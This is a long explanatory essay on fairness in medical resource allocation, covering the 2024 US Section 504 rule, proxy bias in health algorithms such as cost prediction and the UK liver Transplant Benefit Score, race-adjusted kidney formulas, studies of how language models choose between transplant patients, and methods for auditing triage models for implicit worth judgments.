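Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including most American hospitals. The 2020 complaints relied on it, but the statute has no specific provisions on triage. HHS supplied the detail in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a rule that took effect on 8 July 2024. The advocacy group DREDF explains in *Update on Texas v Kennedy* (2025) that the rule covers the allocation of ventilators in a pandemic.

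The rule bars hospitals from denying or limiting treatment because of stereotypes about a patient's disability or judgments that the patient will be a burden on others, as Blumberg notes in *The 504 Regulations Now Explicitly Prohibit Healthcare Discrimination Based on Disability*. It also bars them from doing so because they believe a disabled person's life has less value than other lives. A separate section, *Value assessment methods* (2024), forbids hospitals to give disabled people less chance of treatment by using a method that "discounts the value of life extension" because of a disability.

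That section would prohibit multiplying Ben's years by 0.6. It may not stop a hospital from counting his years at full value and still ranking him behind Amira because he had fewer. The wording is narrower here than the German court's position, which rules out any use of long-term survival.

Seventeen states challenged the rule in September 2024, in a case now called Texas v. Kennedy. Some later withdrew, and the federal government stopped defending part of its own rule. On 23 September 2026 a federal judge struck down the provisions on community integration, which required services for disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) does not include the sections on medical treatment and value assessment in its list of the main provisions struck down. DREDF confirms that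 the rest of the 2024 rule remains in force, though the judge dismissed the states' other claims in a way that lets them sue again.

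## Scores that stand in for medical need

The American rule of 2024 forbids hospitals to multiply a disabled patient's years by 0.6, and an inspector could find a number like that in a formula. Other formulas contain nothing of the kind and still put some groups of patients behind others. Computers cannot measure medical need directly, so designers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The result can be an implicit worth judgment, a ranking that in effect values some people above others although no rule says so. There are three main routes to it:

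- The formula predicts the wrong quantity, such as a patient's costs in place of illness.
- It predicts the right quantity over a period that suits some patients better than others.
- Its designers fitted it to records of past care, which carry old treatment decisions into new ones.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year in the late 2010s.

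Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used products. They had its scores, its inputs and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims in the previous year, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3 percent for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

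Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe.

The software was built to predict what each patient would cost in the coming year, and it did so well. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so anyone checking the predictions against costs would have found little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they used more emergency care and dialysis. Because everyone in the sample had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport,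 work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

Two hypothetical women have the same diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $14,000 a year. The other cannot leave work on weekdays, and her care costs $8,000. If a model correctly predicts that each woman's costs will stay the same next year, and the extra nurse is assigned by predicted cost, the nurse will go to the first woman, because the second has had less care and therefore looks healthier.

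To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different quantity, and compared the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores:

| Quantity predicted | Black patients in the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
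| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7 percent. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent if the bias were removed. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so 26.7 percent is a better guide to what changing the target can achieve.

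Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9 percent.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers and the company then planned to build better health measures into future versions. The study's patients date from 2013 to 2015, so its findings about the product are out of date, but the mistake was not limited to one company.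 An actuarial society that compared the ten most widely used tools had also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Five years in place of a lifetime

Britain's system for allocating livers predicts survival, which is much closer to medical need than cost is. Before 2018, the local transplant centre usually had the first offer of a liver and gave it to the sickest suitable patient. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, most livers from brain-dead donors now go to a named adult on a national list. The health service expected the change to add life-years and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

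A computer ranks the patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score is a patient's predicted survival with the donated liver minus their predicted survival without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the offer. The score counts only the first five years of survival.

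Suppose Leila is 28 and Martin is 64, and both could use the same liver. (The figures are invented, and the real score is in days.)

| Expected years alive | Leila | Martin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next five years, with the transplant | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Next five years, without it | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Gain that the score counts | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Whole life, with the transplant | 40 | 14 |
| Whole life, without it | 6 | 2 |
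| Gain over a whole life | 34 | 12 |

Martin gets the liver, although Leila would gain almost three times as many years. Even a transplant certain to succeed could not raise her score above 1.5, because she can expect to live 3.5 of the next five years without one.

The limit also makes predicted survival after surgery similar across patients. About 85 percent of recipients survive for five years, so the prediction with a transplant is around 4.5 years for most groups. Patients' scores therefore differ mainly because of how soon they would die without one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although its designers had presented its ability to predict survival after transplant as its main advantage over the old system. In practice, using the score is closer to treating the sickest first than to saving the most years of life.

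That can be defended, because Leila will probably still be alive when the next suitable liver arrives, and Martin probably won't. But the shortage of livers never ends, so next year someone as ill as Martin may be ahead of her, and she may become too ill for the operation while she waits.

The designers chose five years because those data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the limit would underestimate what younger people gain. It also wanted the scheme to recognise their prospects of career and family and their "contribution to society compared with older adult patients". The first objection is based on the scheme's own aim of gaining life-years, but recognising career, family and contribution would mean counting social worth. Some doctors have also argued from responsibility, saying that young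 patients were usually born with liver disease or developed it early, whereas older ones more often became ill through drinking. Leila's case can be made without appealing to social worth or responsibility.

A longer period could disadvantage disabled people, which is why Germany's constitutional court objected to using long-term survival in triage. A short period protects Ben, the wheelchair user in the ventilator example, but disadvantages Leila. Choosing the period therefore sets a policy on age and disability, even when the designers choose it to suit the data.

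### Younger patients on the liver list

A 2024 modelling study of patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit provides the clearest evidence of the effect on age. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease by the standard British measure, but the formula gave the older group a median benefit of 1,317 days and the younger group 706. It predicted almost the same survival after surgery for both groups, but predicted that without a transplant a typical older patient would live 263 days and a typical younger one 861. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list.

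Waiting times changed in the same direction. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* (2023), patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average before the scheme, about 40 days longer than those over 60. By 2023 that gap had grown to 156 days. The headline is misleading because the gap roughly quadrupled, not the wait. These figures are raw averages, which don't account for differences in disease or blood group.

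Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with a liver complication of cystic fibrosis, was one of the patients waiting. A *Financial Times* investigation, summarised by Narayanan and colleagues, reported that she learned of the score by accident, that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes.

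The reply disproves the claim that it was impossible, but it does not show that these patients got a fair share, which would require comparing them with equally ill older patients. More than two-thirds of the 418 transplants also bypassed the score. Transplant centres still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), the response to the official review from a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, describes this as a lifeline for some patients whom the score disadvantages.

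The health service's main defence is that the scheme prevents deaths. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) covers a longer period. Among patients who joined the list before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Among those who joined afterwards, the figure ranged from 6 to 12 percent, depending on the year they joined. These figures give no sign of a lasting fall, but they don't show that the scheme stopped working, because the later period includes the pandemic.

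Even a large fall in deaths on the waiting list would not settle the question about Leila, because that total counts a death at 28 the same as a death at 64. Like the five-year limit, it leaves out the later years a younger patient could lose. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any adjustment in favour of one group would inevitably disadvantage another. He was right, but the 2018 adjustment also favoured one group and disadvantaged another.

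The health service updated the score's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, but neither change removed the five-year limit. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked an official review to count more of the years beyond that limit, reconsider the weight given to age, and take account of quality of life on the waiting list. One patient who waited more than three years for a liver wrote that they were too ill to work by the second year and were "existing" instead of living. Counting such suffering as need would raise a patient's priority, unlike the quality-of-life adjustments that counted against disabled patients.

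By September 2025 the review's draft recommended that age no longer count as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support endorsed this, along with a score based on need that would include quality of life, a tool for calculating a patient's priority, and an immediate right of appeal. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation under Ian Rowe, a co-author of the Edinburgh modelling study, and Lisa Mumford. PSC Support had complained that earlier changes went unimplemented for more than five years, so patients may still wait some time for these.

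Without age, the formula would no longer treat Leila's youth as evidence that she can wait, but it still would not count her 34 years. She would rank level with an equally ill patient of 64. Narayanan and colleagues prefer to collect better data, or to adjust the ranking so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair. Adjusting the ranking would require someone to define what society considers fair, which no one has had to do under the present score.

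### Records of past treatment

A formula can also predict the right outcome over the right period and still mislead if its data reflect the care patients received. In a well-known case that Narayanan and colleagues describe, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely than others to develop complications. These patients did have fewer complications in the records, because hospitals had sent them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could safely go without intensive care would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their risk. Researchers noticed the problem before anyone used the model.

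The liver score had a similar flaw that went unnoticed for longer. Its first version predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. The designers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the two groups probably differed in other ways, such as age or general health. For most of the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The 2022 update was meant to correct this.

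In American kidney transplantation, the distortion came from an openly stated adjustment for race. Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys work from the level of creatinine in the blood, adjusting for age and sex. A standard formula from 2009 also raised the estimate by 15.9 percent if the patient was Black. In the studies behind the formula, Black participants had better measured kidney function, on average, than white participants with the same creatinine level.

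The adjustment affected access to transplants because a candidate who is not on dialysis starts to earn waiting time only when the estimate falls to 20. A Black man whose estimate is 20 without the race term has an adjusted estimate of 23.2, so he does not qualify until the unadjusted figure drops to about 17.3. If he loses two units a year, he starts earning time about 16 months later than a white man with the same blood test. That gap lasts as long as he is on the list, and waiting time is a large part of a candidate's priority for a kidney.

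In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race, and in 2022 the national transplant network prohibited race-based estimates in kidney listing. A new formula alone would not have changed the old dates that the computer used to rank patients. From January 2023 the network therefore required transplant programmes to look for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race term, and to give them the waiting time they had lost. By early 2024 more than 14,000 candidates had gained time. The correction could not help people who had died waiting, or whom doctors had never referred because their estimated kidney function was too high.

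Supporters of the race term could fairly say that it made estimates from creatinine alone more accurate on average. But a group average can be badly wrong for an individual, and a second blood marker, cystatin C, allows good estimates without asking about race. Ignoring race does not always help Black patients, however. SOFA, the pandemic triage score, did not correct for the same difference in creatinine, which lowered Black patients' priority because a worse kidney result counts against the patient in that score. On the transplant list a worse result counts in the patient's favour, so correcting for the difference harmed Black patients.

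### Error or worth judgment

One way to tell an error from a value judgment is to imagine the same formula with perfect predictions. The asthma and cancer mistakes would disappear, and so would the delay for Black kidney patients, because an exact measurement of kidney function needs no adjustment for race. These were errors about patients' bodies, but they harmed particular groups, and patients who died because of them were harmed just as much as if the errors had been intended.

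Perfect predictions would not help Leila, because she really would gain only 1.3 years in the next five. They would not help the woman who cannot get to a specialist either, because her care really would cost less. Both rankings follow from what the designers decided to count. Removing race or age from the inputs does not change that decision. The lists of inputs that health services tend to publish do not reveal it.

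People can choose what a score counts without judging anyone's worth. Giving priority to the patients who will die soonest is a respectable principle, and nothing suggests that the designers of the liver score thought less of the young. But they were wrong to describe the scheme as one that gains the most life, because it mainly prioritises urgency. That error was easier to excuse as an oversight before the patient group's warning in 2015. An organisation that keeps a proxy after learning whom it disadvantages needs to defend that choice.

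The cost proxy comes closer to a judgment of worth, because past spending partly reflects whom the health system has been willing to treat. The manufacturer treated the finding as an error and began work on a different target for the algorithm to predict. It could have replied that future cost was the right target because the programmes exist partly to save money, which Obermeyer and colleagues accept. A hospital that took this position would have to explain to the sicker patient why the nurse was going to a healthier one on whom it already spent more.

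## How language models choose between patients

The designers of the liver score chose which factors it counts, and anyone can look them up. Nobody chooses these factors for a large language model before a user asks it which of two patients should get a kidney. Researchers have to infer which factors affect its answers by giving it many pairs of patients and recording which one it picks.

This work is still experimental, because American kidneys go to patients under the national transplant network's rules. But Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* that in 2024 a Duke University institute announced a project to use generative AI to match donors with recipients. Patients also ask language models for medical advice, and some of their questions are about fairness and priority.

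### Age, drinking and dependents

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had answered the same questions. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All of them date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the much stronger models released since may answer differently.

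One set of 14 questions described two patients by their age, how many drinks they had a day before diagnosis and their number of dependents. In nine of the questions, the patients differed in only one of these. Like most people, the models usually chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker. They agreed with people less on dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models agreed with most people when dependents were the only difference, but not when age and drinking differed too.

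Another set of questions used eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally gave age the most weight, but they might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had also had cancer. The DeepSeek models always chose the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

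Suppose a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old who rarely drank need the same kidney. DeepSeek-V3 would give it to the younger patient and Llama 3.3 to the older one, almost every time. If a hospital followed such advice, who got the kidney would depend on which company's model the hospital had bought.

Dickerson and colleagues also used harder cases, in which patients differed in criminal record, obesity, time on the waiting list and the number of hours they could work after the transplant. The models often favored the patient with fewer serious crimes, even when people gave more weight to dependents or drinking habits. The models also gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and to working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

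Criminal record and working hours are the factors in these experiments closest to social worth. The Seattle committee likewise weighed "past performance and future potential". But a model might treat working hours as a sign that a patient will recover well, and its choices alone cannot show whether it is judging medical benefit or social worth. To find out, an experimenter would have to state that both patients will recover equally well and see whether working hours still affect the choice.

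The models almost never chose to flip a coin when given the option. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, though still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. Even when they had to pick a patient, people varied more in their answers than any of the models did. About 17 percent of people's answers differed from the most common human answer, while between 0.2 and 6 percent of each model's answers differed from its own most common one.

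Dickerson and colleagues justify comparing one model with a crowd by pointing out that a hospital would consult one system over and over. This is a good reason, even though a single person asked the same question 60 times would be consistent too. A model that always ranks heavy drinkers last will do so in every hospital that uses it, while a committee whose membership changes will sometimes decide differently.

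### When only past conduct differs

Three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, later tested 12 newer models on blame in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (August 2026). The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, in which a model generates working before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations.

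In the main experiment, two patients need a kidney. Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure, and Patient A did not. Patient B has since stopped and is unlikely to start again. The doctor expects both patients to recover equally well and live equally long. The model can choose either patient or decide randomly. The human answers come from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues.

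People chose the blameless patient 67.6 percent of the time, Patient B 3.2 percent, and a random decision the remaining 29 percent or so. Reasoning models chose the blameless patient only 9.4 percent of the time, and other models 24.7 percent. Across all configurations, 82.6 percent of answers were to decide randomly.

A few models differed sharply from the rest. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the blameless patient and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but chose Patient B in about a fifth of its answers, which is hard to explain under any view of blame. GPT-5.4-mini also accounts for much of the reasoning models' 9.4 percent.

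The models treated Patient B as at least partly to blame. In a related set of questions, they rated patients' responsibility for their own harmful behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, close to people's rating of 4.42. But the models were more inclined than people to call it unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9). Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgment and consequence, though it need not be an inconsistency. A doctor can think that a patient is to blame and still think that blame should not decide who gets an organ. Some of the people Moorlock and colleagues interviewed held this view.

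To see whether the models connected the two judgments, the researchers collected 450 written explanations from five reasoning configurations. In 279 cases, the model rated the patient highly responsible and still decided randomly. In 97 percent of those explanations, the model acknowledged the responsibility and gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. The researchers classified most of the explanations by keyword search, and the text from the two OpenAI models was an explanation written on request rather than the model's actual reasoning. The result shows which reasons accompany the choice but is weaker evidence of what produces it.

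Whether Patient B could have known the risk affected the models' judgments much more than people's. When neither patient knew and the information was hard to get, the models' average rating of Patient B's fault fell from 3.8 to 1.5 out of 7, while people's ratings barely changed. The models also treated a patient who had received false advice much like one who had received none. Assigning less fault when information is hard to get would tend to protect poorer patients, who often have less access to health information.

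The preference for chance depends partly on how the researchers asked. In the main experiment, each model answered a series of questions in one conversation, as the human participants had. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, the share of random decisions fell from 83 to 64 percent. Hosseini and colleagues stress that chance was still the most common answer, but 19 points is a large drop for a change unrelated to the patients.

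### Why the two studies seem to conflict

The models in the earlier study hardly ever flipped a coin, while those in the later one usually left the choice to chance. The wording of the option explains little of this difference. When Hosseini and colleagues tried different labels on five models, the models chose the option in 79.3 percent of answers when it was labeled "decide randomly", 73.5 percent when it was "flip a coin", and even 59.1 percent when it was "decline to choose".

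Their explanation is that patients in the earlier study differed in age, health or dependents, which many people accept as reasons for choosing, so a model had some basis for a decision. In the later study, the patients differed only in past conduct.

But in some of the earlier questions, the patients differed only in how much they drank, and the models still chose the lighter drinker. Those questions gave no prognosis, so a model could take drinking as a sign that the new kidney would do badly. The later study ruled this out by giving both patients the same life expectancy. The same distinction separates Helen, whose drinking threatens her new liver, from Paul, who stopped years ago. On this reading, the models treat drinking as evidence of how a transplant will go but usually not as a fault, which is roughly what the transplant network's ethics committee recommends.

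A further experiment gives this only slight support. Hosseini and colleagues also asked about hip replacements, where smoking does not cause the disease but makes infection after surgery more likely. The models chose the non-smoker 23 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for kidneys. The rise was not statistically significant, and most of it came from a few configurations.

The two studies have only one model in common, Llama 3.3 70B, and neither study asked its full set of models both kinds of question. Newer training could therefore also explain part of the difference.

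### Records from the real waiting list

Murray and colleagues used records of donors and candidates from the American transplant network instead of invented patients. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which are also old now.

The first test was a simple check of whether a kidney suited a candidate, based on blood type, height and weight. Even when the instructions spelled out the criteria, the models were right only 80 to 88 percent of the time, while a few lines of ordinary code would get every case right. Under those instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never approved an unsuitable match, but it missed half of the suitable ones.

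The researchers then gave the models 15 suitable candidates for each of 20 kidneys and asked them to choose one candidate or rank all 15. The records included sex, ethnicity, education and whether the candidate worked for income. In one version, the researchers left out blood type, height and weight, which should have made little difference because every candidate had already met the criteria for all three.

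Withholding the three medical facts greatly changed how often the models chose white patients, who were 41 percent of the candidates. With all the information, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a white candidate 121 times out of 300, almost exactly in proportion. Without the three facts, it did so 49 times. GPT-4o's count also fell, from 120 to 54, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's rose from 81 to 142.

These numbers are weaker evidence of ethnic preference than they seem. The 300 choices covered only 20 kidneys, with 15 attempts at each, so a model that reliably picked a different candidate for five of the kidneys could change the total by 75. The candidates also differed in waiting time and distance from the donor, and these differences often appeared in the models' stated reasons. For one kidney, all three models ranked the same two candidates lowest. Both had blood type AB and could accept a kidney of any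 blood type, which was a sensible reason to let them wait. To isolate the effect of ethnicity, researchers would have to change it while keeping everything else about the candidate the same.

Murray and colleagues analyzed the full rankings with Borda scores, a method from voting theory. The top candidate of 15 gets 14 points, the next 13, and the last none, so the average is 7. A group's average score can reveal a disadvantage in the middle of the list that a count of winners would miss. They conclude that all three models ranked women and Asian candidates higher when the medical facts were missing. But in their own data, Gemini 2.0 Pro's average score fell from 7.64 to 6.99 for women and from 8.25 to 5.96 for Asian candidates. The safer conclusion is that the rankings were sensitive to facts that should no longer have mattered, and that the models reacted differently.

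### Learning weights from the public

Most of these studies treat human choices as the standard. In an earlier paper, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) went further and built human choices into a program for kidney exchange. In kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Often several sets produce the same number, so the program must have a way to break the tie.

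The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four facts about patients that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Among the factors to consider, participants named age 80 times, health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. The survey had given age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers used these three factors to create the eight profiles that Dickerson and colleagues later reused.

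Another 289 people then chose one profile from every possible pair, making 28 choices each. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each profile with the Bradley-Terry model. If two profiles have scores *p* and *q*, the chance that a random participant prefers the first is *p* / (*p* + *q*).

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | How often people chose this profile | Score |
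| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | Healthy | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

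The formula predicts that people would prefer the top profile to the next one 81 percent of the time (1 / 1.236). A score measures how widely people share a preference, and nearly everyone can share a preference that each holds only weakly. As Freedman and colleagues point out, the result therefore doesn't mean that saving the first patient is four times as important.

The new program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number, so it never reduces the number of transplants to help a favoured patient. In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary program and the new one both matched about 62 percent of pairs. The ordinary program treated all eight patient profiles alike, while the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile.

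A tie-breaker can therefore matter a great deal. Almost all of the effect fell on pairs that were already hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. When the researchers replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results hardly changed.

Freedman and colleagues presented this as a demonstration and advised against using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants were not representative, and most of them presumably didn't know the prognosis of someone whose skin cancer is in remission. The weight on drinking is also ambiguous. Participants counted heavy drinking against a patient more than they counted a past cancer, but we can't tell from the profiles whether they expected the drinker to do worse or thought the drinker deserved less. A program that used the weights would apply whatever mixture of prediction and blame the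 participants had in mind.

### Opinions that move

Fitting a model to people's choices assumes that people have settled preferences for it to learn. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their reasons. Four changed their minds during the interview, in some cases about whether dependents should count. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their answers.

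The interviewers took two comparisons from a study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people changed their answers when they saw the same pair again later. The 20 participants split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other. In the coin-flip experiment that Dickerson and colleagues reused, people chose the coin across nearly all the questions, not just one or two especially hard ones.

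People also reasoned in ways that a simple list of weights cannot capture. One participant thought losing a parent was so terrible for one child that a patient's second child should make no difference. Others counted dependents only if they were young, or considered waiting time only when the patients were otherwise similar. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each child would misrepresent all of them.

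Dickerson and colleagues tried to teach language models these preferences. They took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four small open models on 30 of each person's decisions, and tested them on the other ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58 percent of the choices before training and 77 percent afterwards. A decision tree, a simpler program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, reached 78 percent. So for questions about age, drinking and dependents, the language model was no more accurate than a program whose rules are far easier to inspect.

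Training also made the models choose the coin more often, but they had learned only roughly how often people hesitate, not why. More than 60 percent of their undecided answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person was undecided.

Even a model that matched public opinion perfectly would need a rule for choosing when the public is divided. If 60 percent of people prefer one patient, a model that always follows the majority gives that patient the kidney every time, and the views of the other 40 percent have no effect. A model that copied the split would choose the same patient 60 times out of 100. This is a weighted lottery with odds set by an opinion poll, and it needs its own defence. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing users several plausible recommendations and how common each one is. This would at least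 show the disagreement, though a doctor would still have to pick one.

### Should a model agree with the public?

Even if better methods solved these problems and a model could reproduce what most people stably prefer, the evidence so far suggests that it would often break the rules of medical ethics. Most people in the study by Chan and colleagues gave the kidney to the blameless patient, although the AMA's opinion excludes a patient's contribution to the illness as a criterion. Most people also favour patients with dependents, another criterion the opinion excludes.

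Social worth has some support. In the survey by Freedman and colleagues, seven people said a kidney policy should consider contribution to society, and three said it should not. The split was 18 to 5 for dependents and 9 to 4 for criminal record. Most participants mentioned none of these three factors, but each had more supporters than opponents. The researchers dropped them because participants mentioned them less often than age and health. A lower cut-off for mentions would have brought several of the Seattle committee's factors into the program.

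Training on human choices can have the same effect. After Dickerson and colleagues trained their models on people's decisions, the models became less likely to choose the patient with fewer dependents. This was an improvement by the researchers' measure, but under the AMA's standard the number of dependents should not affect the choice. Members of the Seattle committee could at least challenge one another's reasons. A model trained only on their votes would learn to favor churchgoing fathers from data that left out any objections.

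The newer models that decided randomly between a blameless patient and a former smoker were further from public opinion and closer to the AMA's position. Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing this difference without taking sides. That is wise, because disagreeing with the public is a fault in a model only if the public's view is the right standard.

A serious democratic reply is that the public pays for much of the health system and donates the organs, so it seems wrong for a profession to overrule what most people think is fair. Professional codes are also opinions, and they change. Social worth once had considerable support among American medical directors. And as Freedman and colleagues note, medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

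The reply is right that doctors are not the only people qualified to answer these questions, but it is less convincing as a defence of fitting a model to survey answers. The participants in the kidney-exchange study earned a dollar each and took seven minutes on average to make 28 choices, or about 15 seconds per choice. They did not hear opposing arguments or have to defend their answers. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their views as soon as they had to give reasons, so quick answers may not represent what the same people would think after a discussion.

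Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss an issue at length and try to agree on a policy. An assembly could hear from patients, doctors and people with disabilities, and would have to publish its rule and the reasons for it. Unlike the Seattle committee, it would not work in secret or compare individual candidates.

An assembly could still adopt a policy that treats some patients as worth less than others, however carefully it deliberates. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their profiles because most participants thought it should not count. That safeguard would have failed if most participants had approved of using race, yet few people would accept such approval as a reason to build race into the program. Approval by an assembly would not be a sufficient reason either. In its 2021 ruling on triage, Germany's constitutional court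 set a limit of this kind for disability.

The public has the strongest claim to decide the rules when every option treats patients as equals, as when the transplant network asked people how to weigh urgency against survival in allocating lungs. That claim is weakest when a proposal would rank patients by their value to others. Dependents are the hardest case, and an assembly might reasonably let having them break a tie between patients. But a hospital could then apply that rule with an ordinary program, without needing a language model to guess what the public wanted.

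A model that leaves the choice to chance has no more democratic authority for doing so. No assembly or legislature chose that policy for kidneys, and surveys suggest that most people dislike lotteries. The models' preference for chance, whatever in their training produced it, weakened when researchers merely asked their questions one at a time.

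## Testing AI systems for implicit worth judgments

A test for implicit worth judgments has to establish whether a language model changed its choice between two patients because of something about the patients or because of how the researcher asked. One method, the counterfactual audit, changes a single non-medical detail of a case and checks whether the system's output changes. Another, forced choice, makes a model choose between pairs of outcomes many times and calculates from the choices how much weight the model gives each outcome. The audit is closer to hospital work because the output it examines is an urgency level that a nurse might act on. Forced choice can test comparisons that no triage record contains, such as how many lives of one nationality a model would trade for one of another, but the resulting numbers are harder to interpret.

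### One added line

Suppose an auditor gives a model the record of a six-year-old with a fever, a cough and a fast pulse, and the model assigns level 3 on the Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is the most urgent and 5 the least. The auditor then adds a line saying that the family is homeless, changes nothing else and runs the model again. A 4 is a shift towards undertriage, because the child would now wait longer, and a 2 is a shift towards overtriage. The auditor repeats this with hundreds of records and counts the shifts in each direction separately. If 10 percent of children moved one level down in urgency and 10 percent moved one level up, the average change would be zero, even though the added line had affected one child in five.

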